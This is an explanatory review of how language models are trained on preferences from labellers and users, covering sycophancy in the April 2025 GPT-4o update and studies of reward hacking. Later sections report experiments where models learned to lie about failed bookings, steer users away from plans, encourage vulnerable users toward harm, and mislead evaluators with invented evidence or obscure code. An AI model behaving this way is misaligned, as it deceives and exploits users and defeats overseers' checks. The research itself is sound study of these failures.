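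The formula can also count careful judgement as inconsistency. Prompts about self-harm range from a parent asking which objects to lock away to someone asking how to use them. An annotator who separates these clearly will have more varied ratings within the theme than one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous. This could partly explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings for harm.

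Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a reward model. In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding labellers who agreed less with other people did not improve their reward model, and that keeping low-confidence ratings was better than discarding them. However, a labeller can disagree with others and still be entirely consistent.

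Repeating some questions is a cheap way to detect unstable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them adds about 5% to the cost, or $250 on a budget of $5,000. Developers cannot easily avoid unstable ratings by hiring different people, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

Repeated questions and agreement checks would not expose labellers who paste the prompt and answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. They might even make those labellers look better. Suppose that any two labellers agree 72% of the time, and that 30% of them start using the same chatbot, which always makes the same choice and agrees with human labellers 72% of the time. In 9% of pairs, both labellers would use the chatbot and always agree. Overall agreement would rise to 0.09 × 100% + 0.91 × 72%, or about 74.5%, which would look like an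 improvement to the developer.

### The case for labellers

Labellers can do work that users would not. For InstructGPT, they ranked up to nine answers to one prompt, which a user with a deadline is unlikely to do. A developer can also ask them to write prompts about a rare but important situation, instead of waiting for enough users to encounter it. Lambert reports that writing prompts and working on very difficult tasks are now the main uses of human data besides ratings.

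Developers sometimes need raters to apply a shared standard. For example, a developer will not want users who ask for dangerous instructions to decide whether the model should provide them. It can instead give labellers a rule, discuss difficult cases with them and correct those who misapply it. Labellers are also more accountable than anonymous users, because the developer can ask why they chose an answer and stop using their ratings if the reasons are poor.

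Labellers can also be a safeguard. During Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project, a coding error reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce what labellers had rated lowest, which was sexually explicit text they had been told to reject. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt training, much as a factory worker can stop a production line.

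Perhaps the strongest argument for outside labellers is that an answer that flatters the user does not flatter them. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers that if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false assumption. A user who believed she had been in jail might rate the correction poorly, but a labeller has little reason to mind it. Labellers lose some of this impartiality when they rate answers to their own prompts, especially if those prompts express their opinions.

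A developer could have one labeller write the prompt and another rate the answers, with a short note from the writer explaining what they wanted. The rater would then know more about the writer's intent without being the person the answers are meant to please. But this would not remove every bias towards agreeable answers. Lambert warns that sycophancy in preference data reflects human tendencies that labelling instructions often fail to cover, and a rater may like a warm, agreeable tone even when the model is agreeing with someone else.

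## Learning from users at work on their own tasks

People who use a chatbot for their own tasks judge its answers all the time, but they seldom fill in a rating form. The tenant who asked for a shorter email might click a thumbs-up, soften a sentence before sending it, or type "you left out the dates". Each of these actions gives the developer some evidence of what she wanted, but can also have other causes.

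| What the user does | What it can reveal about their intent | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up or down | Whether the answer suited them overall | Politeness, or their mood after earlier answers |
| Picks one of two answers | Which one fits their purpose better | A random click to get back to work |
| Edits the answer | Which words were wrong, and what they wanted instead | New information, or a change of mind |
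| Rephrases the request | That the answer missed the point | Curiosity about a second version |
| Complains in the next message | What was missing or mistaken | A wish that arose only on reading the answer, or the user's own error |
| Keeps or deletes suggested code | Whether the code was usable | Accepting it in order to rewrite it, or a change of plan |
| Comes back another day | Whether the tool is worth using at all | Habit, or an employer's choice of software |

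Edits and complaints contain the most detail. If the tenant changes "I demand" to "could you please", the developer can see what was wrong with the draft and how to fix it. A thumbs-down would show only that the tenant disliked the draft. Gao and colleagues (2024) designed a method called PRELUDE that infers a user's preferences from such edits.

### Which users leave feedback

Much of the research uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. About 27% retried an earlier request and included feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Another 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1% expressed praise.

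Counts of how often users give feedback differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. The two papers probably define feedback differently, since Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and questions asking for missing information. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback.

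Complaints outnumber praise in all these counts, which can happen even when most users are satisfied, if dissatisfied users are more likely to comment. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. If 2% of the good answers draw praise and 20% of the bad ones draw complaints, the developer receives 16 compliments and 40 complaints, so 71% of the feedback is negative although 80% of the answers were good. To correct for this, the developer would need to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users stay silent, which it cannot learn from the messages alone. Some users also don't complain about a bad answer because they haven't noticed the problem.

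The people who do comment may have unusual aims. Liu and colleagues also studied conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen prompts. The researchers read these prompts and found that users often praised the model for going along with a request it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce this compliance. Refusals do not explain the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

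A few heavy users cannot represent the rest. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from just ten, and the first model did better on new conversations. Even the 1,268 were a select group, because the researchers had kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback.

### Separating careless clicks from real choices

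When a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, some users read both and others click at random. A developer cannot easily test users by asking the same question twice, as it could with a labeller. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking the two answers from two different models, one of which is better on average. Users who read carefully should then pick the stronger model's answers more often than users who don't. In the paper's model, user j picks the stronger model's answer with probability

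$$P_j = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where μ is how often careful raters prefer the stronger model, and η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time, someone who clicks at random 50%, and someone halfway between 65%.

The developer sees only the clicks, so it has to estimate each user's attentiveness and the mix of attentive and careless users together. An expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm can do this. It starts with a guess about the mix, then uses that guess and each user's clicks to calculate how likely the user is to have each level of attentiveness. It then revises the guess to fit these results, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

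Suppose half the users are fully attentive and pick the stronger model with probability μ = 0.8, while the rest click at random. A user who picks the stronger model in 30 of 50 comparisons has about a 1% chance of being attentive. With 33 the chance is 48%, and with 36 it is 98%. So 50 comparisons are often enough to classify someone, although few people may make that many.

The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the simulation mixed in random ones. They then trained a small language model on the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which most of the studies below also use. DPO does without a separate reward model and adjusts the language model to reduce this loss on each pair of answers:

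$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction compares how likely the model is to write an answer now with how likely it was before training. The loss falls as the preferred answer, y_w, becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, y_l. This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but uses the change in an answer's likelihood instead of its score.

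Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one in all four main tests, by between one and six percentage points. The benefit depended on how far apart the two answering models were:

| How often careful raters prefer the stronger model | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered by estimated attentiveness | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
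|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter works when one model's answers are nearly always better, but the developer may already know this. It fails when the two models are equally good overall and the choice depends on what the user needs, which is when the user's own judgement is most valuable.

The filter can also mistake an unusual preference for carelessness. Suppose the weaker model writes shorter answers, and a busy user picks them half the time because they are quicker to read. Her choices would look the same as random clicks, so the developer would discard them. *Users as Annotators* suggests grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account to handle such differences. The simulated users' preferences all came from one reward model, so the experiment could not show how many real preferences the filter would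 remove.

### Turning complaints into preference data

A complaint identifies a bad answer, but DPO also needs a better one to compare it with, so Shi and colleagues use GPT-4 to write one. GPT-4 first looks for messages that express dissatisfaction, using nine criteria such as a request for revision or a report of a factual error. The conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarises what the user seems to want, for example "concise and direct answers", and uses this summary as its instruction for writing a new answer, which becomes the preferred one. Because some users want harmful material, Shi and colleagues also instruct GPT-4 to keep the answer safe.

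In this version, the user rejected one answer but never saw the other. In a second version, the model being trained writes both answers, so the user saw neither. GPT-4 checked a sample of pairs against summaries of what the users wanted. It judged the answer written to meet those wishes to be better in over 70% of the pairs from GPT-4, but in only about half of those from smaller models. The researchers removed the smaller models' pairs that failed this check. The finished dataset has about 20,000 examples.

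Learning from what a user wrote after the first answer can also teach the model to apply one person's preferences to everyone. When the tenant complains about the missing dates, the model learns to keep dates when someone types "make this shorter", but another tenant might have wanted them gone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The study used a language model to decide which feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 48%. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The rest of the feedback was personal, and a model given only the original prompt cannot determine which users it applies to.

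Jin and colleagues deal with this by giving the model more information about the user. They use a language model to summarise a person's preferences from their earlier conversations, and call this summary a persona. They then train the model using DPO with both the prompt and the persona as input, so it can learn to include statistics for a user who often asks for them without doing so for everyone.

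The researchers create the pairs in two ways. If the user gave feedback, the model rewrites its answer using that feedback, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer. If there was no feedback, the model writes 64 answers and a reward model given the persona scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. In this second method, real people supply the prompts and the history, but the reward model does all the rating.

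Even the first method pairs users' complaints with answers they didn't see. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its answers in the logs with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by Meta. If a user had complained that ChatGPT left out the dates, and Llama's answer included them, the complaint would no longer make sense.

### Comparing the trained models

Shi and colleagues tested whether users' feedback is better than ratings by an AI model. They trained three small models on their own dataset and, separately, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset assembled from existing collections of instructions. For the UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers. They used two versions of each dataset for each model, one with answers by GPT-4 and one with answers by the model itself, which made six comparisons.

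On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, the models trained on WildFeedback won all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.9 points. They won five of six on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, after a correction for answer length. On a test set of requests whose original answers had disappointed real users, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% to 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw what the user had wanted.

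GPT-4 did all the judging, and it had also summarised the users' wishes. On the type of comparison used in the test set, it agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time. The researchers had selected test cases in which the user wanted what many others wanted, so the test doesn't show whether the models learned to serve people with less common needs.

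The larger problem is that the two datasets contain different prompts. WildFeedback's prompts average about 1,000 tokens and include whole conversations, while UltraFeedback's average 159. The models may have improved because they were trained on realistic requests, regardless of who judged the answers.

For a fairer comparison, Jin and colleagues trained two models on the same user requests, one with rewrites that took account of the user's feedback and the other with new answers written without it. They also compared reward models with and without access to the persona. They gave OpenAI's o3 each test user's earlier conversations and had it judge whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original one.

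| How the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites that used the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% |

Training on rewrites gained 19.5 points, of which 13.8 came without the feedback and 5.7 came from adding it. On AlpacaEval 2, where the judge has no information about individual users, the feedback added only half a point. This is consistent with feedback mainly teaching the model about individual people, but that interpretation depends on o3 correctly predicting what those people would like.

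Much of the benefit also depended on filtering. Training on all the rewrites improved results on the researchers' user-based test by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 when reward models first removed the poor examples. The raw feedback included low-quality prompts, harmful requests and comments that contradicted earlier ones. With filtering, however, a user's complaint counts only if a reward model scores the rewritten answer as better.

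Ten outside raters also each compared answers at 50 randomly chosen turns in the conversations. They preferred the two kinds of model trained with user data to the untrained Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They did not judge the models trained without feedback, so their ratings confirm that the training worked but don't show how much of the gain came from users' feedback.

In a separate test on reasoning, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. Training on the corrected solutions raised the average score on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Here too, the only comparison was with the untrained model.

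### The evidence that feedback can make a model worse

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a more troubling result. From each collection of conversations, they took 20,000 answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. In one condition it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the first answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the replacements. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

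| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |
| Vicuna, Chatbot Arena | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four scores on MT-Bench and lowered all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This is plausible, because a model that has seen many users ask for more detail might learn to add detail that nobody requested. The vegan recipe would cause the same problem if the model learned to give it to everyone who asks for pasta.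 Unlike Jin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues gave the model no information about the user, which may partly explain the different results.

They also tried a simpler method, which raises the probability of answers that drew praise and lowers the probability of answers that drew complaints, without using what the user wrote. It left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score with both sets of conversations. Mistral mostly improved, but usually by much less than when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers.

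Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results may reflect a weakness in AI judges. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. A Gemini model then revised the answers. It fixed 86% of the errors by itself, 90% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 96% when given a comment explaining the fix.

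The researchers next looked at cases where the revision made with the comment fixed the error and the one made without it did not. A stronger Gemini model, which was not shown the comment, chose the correct revision just 55% of the time. In real conversations, it chose the revision that addressed the user's complaint only 34% of the time, with ties counted as failures. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of content. AI judges also did worse on problems that a similar model could not fix without help. One judge was right in 88% of the cases it could have fixed alone and 72% of those where it needed the comment.

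This is good evidence that a user can notice a mistake that an AI judge misses. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because the automatic check of whether a revision addressed the complaint agreed poorly with human annotators (κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models on the feedback. Their results are a reason to distrust GPT-4's scores in the earlier experiment, but they don't show that the drop on WildBench was a judging error.

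None of these studies varied only who did the rating. Shi and colleagues also changed the prompts, the others mostly compared using feedback with ignoring it, and the tests of attentiveness had no real users. Isolating the rater's effect would still require something like the crossed experiment described earlier.

### User signals in a live product

Meta tried several user signals while developing chatbots for entertainment and companionship on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Although millions of people were using the product, the reward still came mainly from trained annotators' choices between answers.

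The researchers also trained models to predict whether a user would click a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Both predictions broadly agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices about which version was better. Among several problems the researchers found with using the predictions directly as rewards, users often ignored a useful clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predicted chance of a thumbs-up was higher for long answers than for questions. This is a particular problem for intent alignment, since a question may be the only way to find out what someone wants.

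Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, which made flattery look successful. The balance of positive and negative clicks varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict whether a click would be positive from the activity alone. Some clicks reflected the whole conversation rather than the latest answer. Meta therefore used predictions of users' clicks only as extra scores when choosing which of several generated answers to include in the training data.

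Rewards based on annotators' choices could go wrong too. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 71% of comparisons, an unusually large lead, while the one for internal conversations did so in only 44%. In a live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than its predecessor. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained it too hard to score well on the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

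In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released to the public did better than the version they replaced. The largest improvements were 8.8% in breadth, Meta's term for how regularly people used the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of use among people who used them at all. Depth has to be read together with breadth because it can rise when light users leave. If half of a chatbot's users spend ten minutes on it and half spend two, depth is six minutes. If all the two-minute users leave, depth rises to ten although nobody is better served.

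Engagement is a reasonable goal for a product meant to entertain, but a poor measure of what someone with a task to finish wants. The tenant would be happiest if her first request produced an email she could send, but her leaving would then count against the answer under the ten-minute measure.

Meta found users' conversations valuable even though their clicks were unreliable. In one test, the researchers trained two copies of a model the same way, one on prompts from recent conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

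## Where users' approval departs from what they intended

Someone who rates answers to their own prompt knows what they wanted, but can still misjudge whether an answer provides it.

A tenant may approve of an email that a chatbot wrote to her landlord even though it doesn't do what she intended. She may not know enough housing law to notice that it gives up a right. If the chatbot sends it for her, she may not know whether it arrived. She may enjoy reading that her landlord is entirely to blame. She also rates the email before he has replied, so her rating records her immediate approval, which could change once she has checked the email and seen his response.

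These errors may not average out over many users, as random errors mostly would, because the answer itself can cause them. A chatbot that adds "this email protects all your legal rights" raises the tenant's opinion of the email whether or not the claim is true. If such claims earn more approval, training will make them more common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

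OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer one describes how OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

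Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 points on the main signal, and two changes to the training each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 with both, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the clicks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused. It also said the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

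The company's tests missed the problem too. The model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Users given the new version in a small A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test could hardly have detected the sycophancy, because it measured clicks, side-by-side choices and usage. A model that had learned to win users' approval would also do well on those measures. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

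### How people rate an AI that takes their side

OpenAI did not release its users' ratings, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, directly measured how much agreement attracts people. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

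The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people each read about a conflict from the forum and one AI answer, which either supported the writer's actions or agreed with the forum's verdict. They answered questions about the conflict from the writer's point of view. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set half the chatbots to be sycophantic, and these chatbots endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

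| Effect of a sycophantic answer | Someone else's conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they (or the writer) were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

The points are on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. They may have been less willing to make amends partly because the AI's answers mentioned the other person less often.

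Training can magnify a 9% difference in ratings. Among people discussing their own conflict, sycophantic conversations were rated 0.46 points higher in quality than critical ones, after adjustment. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation would score higher than a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on choices in that proportion would score sycophantic answers higher by ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. If the original model gave each kind of answer equally often, a drift penalty with β at 0.1 would let the trained model give sycophantic answers about 97% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because people comparing two answers side by side might choose differently.

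Whether the higher ratings were mistaken depends on what people wanted. The sycophantic chatbot gave a worse answer to someone who hoped for an outside opinion on an argument with a friend, but may have given what was wanted to someone who hoped for comfort. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants which they wanted, or whether they still approved of the advice weeks later. They measured whether people intended to apologise or make amends, not whether people did so. The effect looks fairly solid. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

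### Training on the approval of susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from repeated training on such approval. Language models played the users and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes answers that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO does not need two answers to the same prompt. After each round of training, the new model talked to the simulated users again.

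In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but only after rating the conversation.

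In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave them to encouragement. The descriptions of this minority contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

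Information about users can help a model serve people who want different things, such as the hospital manager and the statistician. Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that such information also lets a model exploit one group of users without losing the other's approval.

This makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs. Average approval would rise, because the susceptible users are pleased and nobody else notices a change. The researchers also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models, and the scores were often no worse than before training.

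Adding standard safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model still steered users away from making them, which is harder to recognise as harmful.

All these results come from simulated users, which the researchers set up to reward bad answers in situations where they expected trouble. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings, in which users reliably enjoy the harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. They found similar effects in other small models from 2024. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn during training to find susceptible users if they exist, but they don't show how many real users would respond like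 the simulated ones.

### A disputed test with paid raters

An answer can also win approval because the rater cannot check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with paid evaluators on two tasks that have known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote a program. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases they made up. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

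The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts before and after RLHF, using three rewards for training. One was a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors rate answers to their own prompts. Another was based on judgements of answers to the reading task. The third, for programming, was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

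| Task and reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

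Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and doubt that these results are good evidence about ordinary RLHF. Carroll had also co-led the experiments with simulated users. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not judge whether an answer was right. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

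Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. Cutting the passages therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the newer model or the added reasoning must be part of the reason the original pattern did not recur. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

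Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that training software commonly shortens texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents.

Given the critique, the size of the effect is not a reliable guide to RLHF in general. But the evaluators did approve more wrong answers after this training, and the situation it created is realistic. People often ask a chatbot to explain a contract they don't want to read. Their ratings then depend on how convincing the explanation is, much like the scores of a reward model that never saw the passage. However, the chatbot would normally have the whole contract, so it would have a better chance of learning to be accurate than Wen and colleagues' model did.

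### Rating after the outcome is known

If users rate answers too early, a developer could delay the ratings until the real consequences are known, but this is slow and sometimes dangerous. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulate the consequences in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They tested the method mainly on a chatbot that advises shoppers.

A shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one or none. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper would rate the conversation at this point. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens next. For example, the shopper might unpack the television and find that it does not have 8K resolution. The shopper then compares this conversation with another one and says which was better. Training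 uses these choices as usual, with PPO or DPO.

In simplified notation, the values behind the two kinds of rating are

$$V_{\text{immediate}}(y) = E_{s\sim b_y}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = E_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here s is a fact that matters to the shopper, such as whether the television has 8K, and U(s) is how good their decision turns out to be if s is true. b_y is what the shopper believes about s after reading answer y, and P is the simulator's prediction. The chatbot can raise the immediate value just by changing what the shopper believes. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input, the chatbot cannot change P in this way, so it can influence the hindsight value only through what the shopper decides to do.

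Suppose that none of the televisions has 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, which is more than the 0 for an honest answer that leads to no purchase. In hindsight the lie is worth −1. Even if the simulator is wrong 20% of the time, the lie is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, which is still less than 0. The lie would be worth more than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

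This protection depends on the simulator's mistakes being unrelated to the chatbot's claims. If both models wrongly treated all new televisions as having 8K, the simulated shopper would be satisfied every time.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on ratings from simulated shoppers, played by the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They measured shoppers' satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. They also calculated the true value of each decision, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results with PPO:

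| When shoppers gave their ratings | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After training on immediate ratings, shoppers were very satisfied but mostly bought the wrong thing. Using a weaker simulator reduced the benefit of hindsight only slightly. The effects extended beyond shopping. On one test of factual question answering, Llama 3 8B scored 41% before this training, 38% after training on immediate ratings and 52% after training with hindsight.

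The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Right after their decision, people rated the version trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the version trained with hindsight 3.69, so a developer who had only these ratings would have thought the two equally good. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's hardly changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on how many buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

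These shoppers did not set their own tasks, because the researchers gave them their requirements and they spent none of their own money. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never find out. Hindsight ratings could therefore miss the kind of steering that Williams and colleagues saw in their booking task. The outcome was also easy to simulate, because it depended on whether a listed product had a particular feature, whereas a landlord's response to an email is much harder to predict.

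The developer also has to decide how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues assume that each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. The share of the possible value that lies beyond N further periods is then at most γ^(N+1). If γ is 0.9, up to 31% is still unknown after ten further periods and up to about 4% after thirty. If each period is a week, a rating after a few days would leave out most of what matters in the tenant's dispute.

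### Whether paid raters would be safer

Most of these failures can also affect contracted labellers. Labellers may seem safer raters because, unlike the tenant, they have no reason to enjoy hearing that the landlord is to blame.

| Why approval can be wrong | Task-definers | Contracted labellers |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot check the answer | Often, since many people ask because they lack the skill | Also possible, though a developer can hire specialists and allow more time |
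| They see only part of the work | Yes, as with the failed booking | Also possible, though a developer can show them a full record |
| They like being agreed with | Yes | Probably less, since the answer is not about them |
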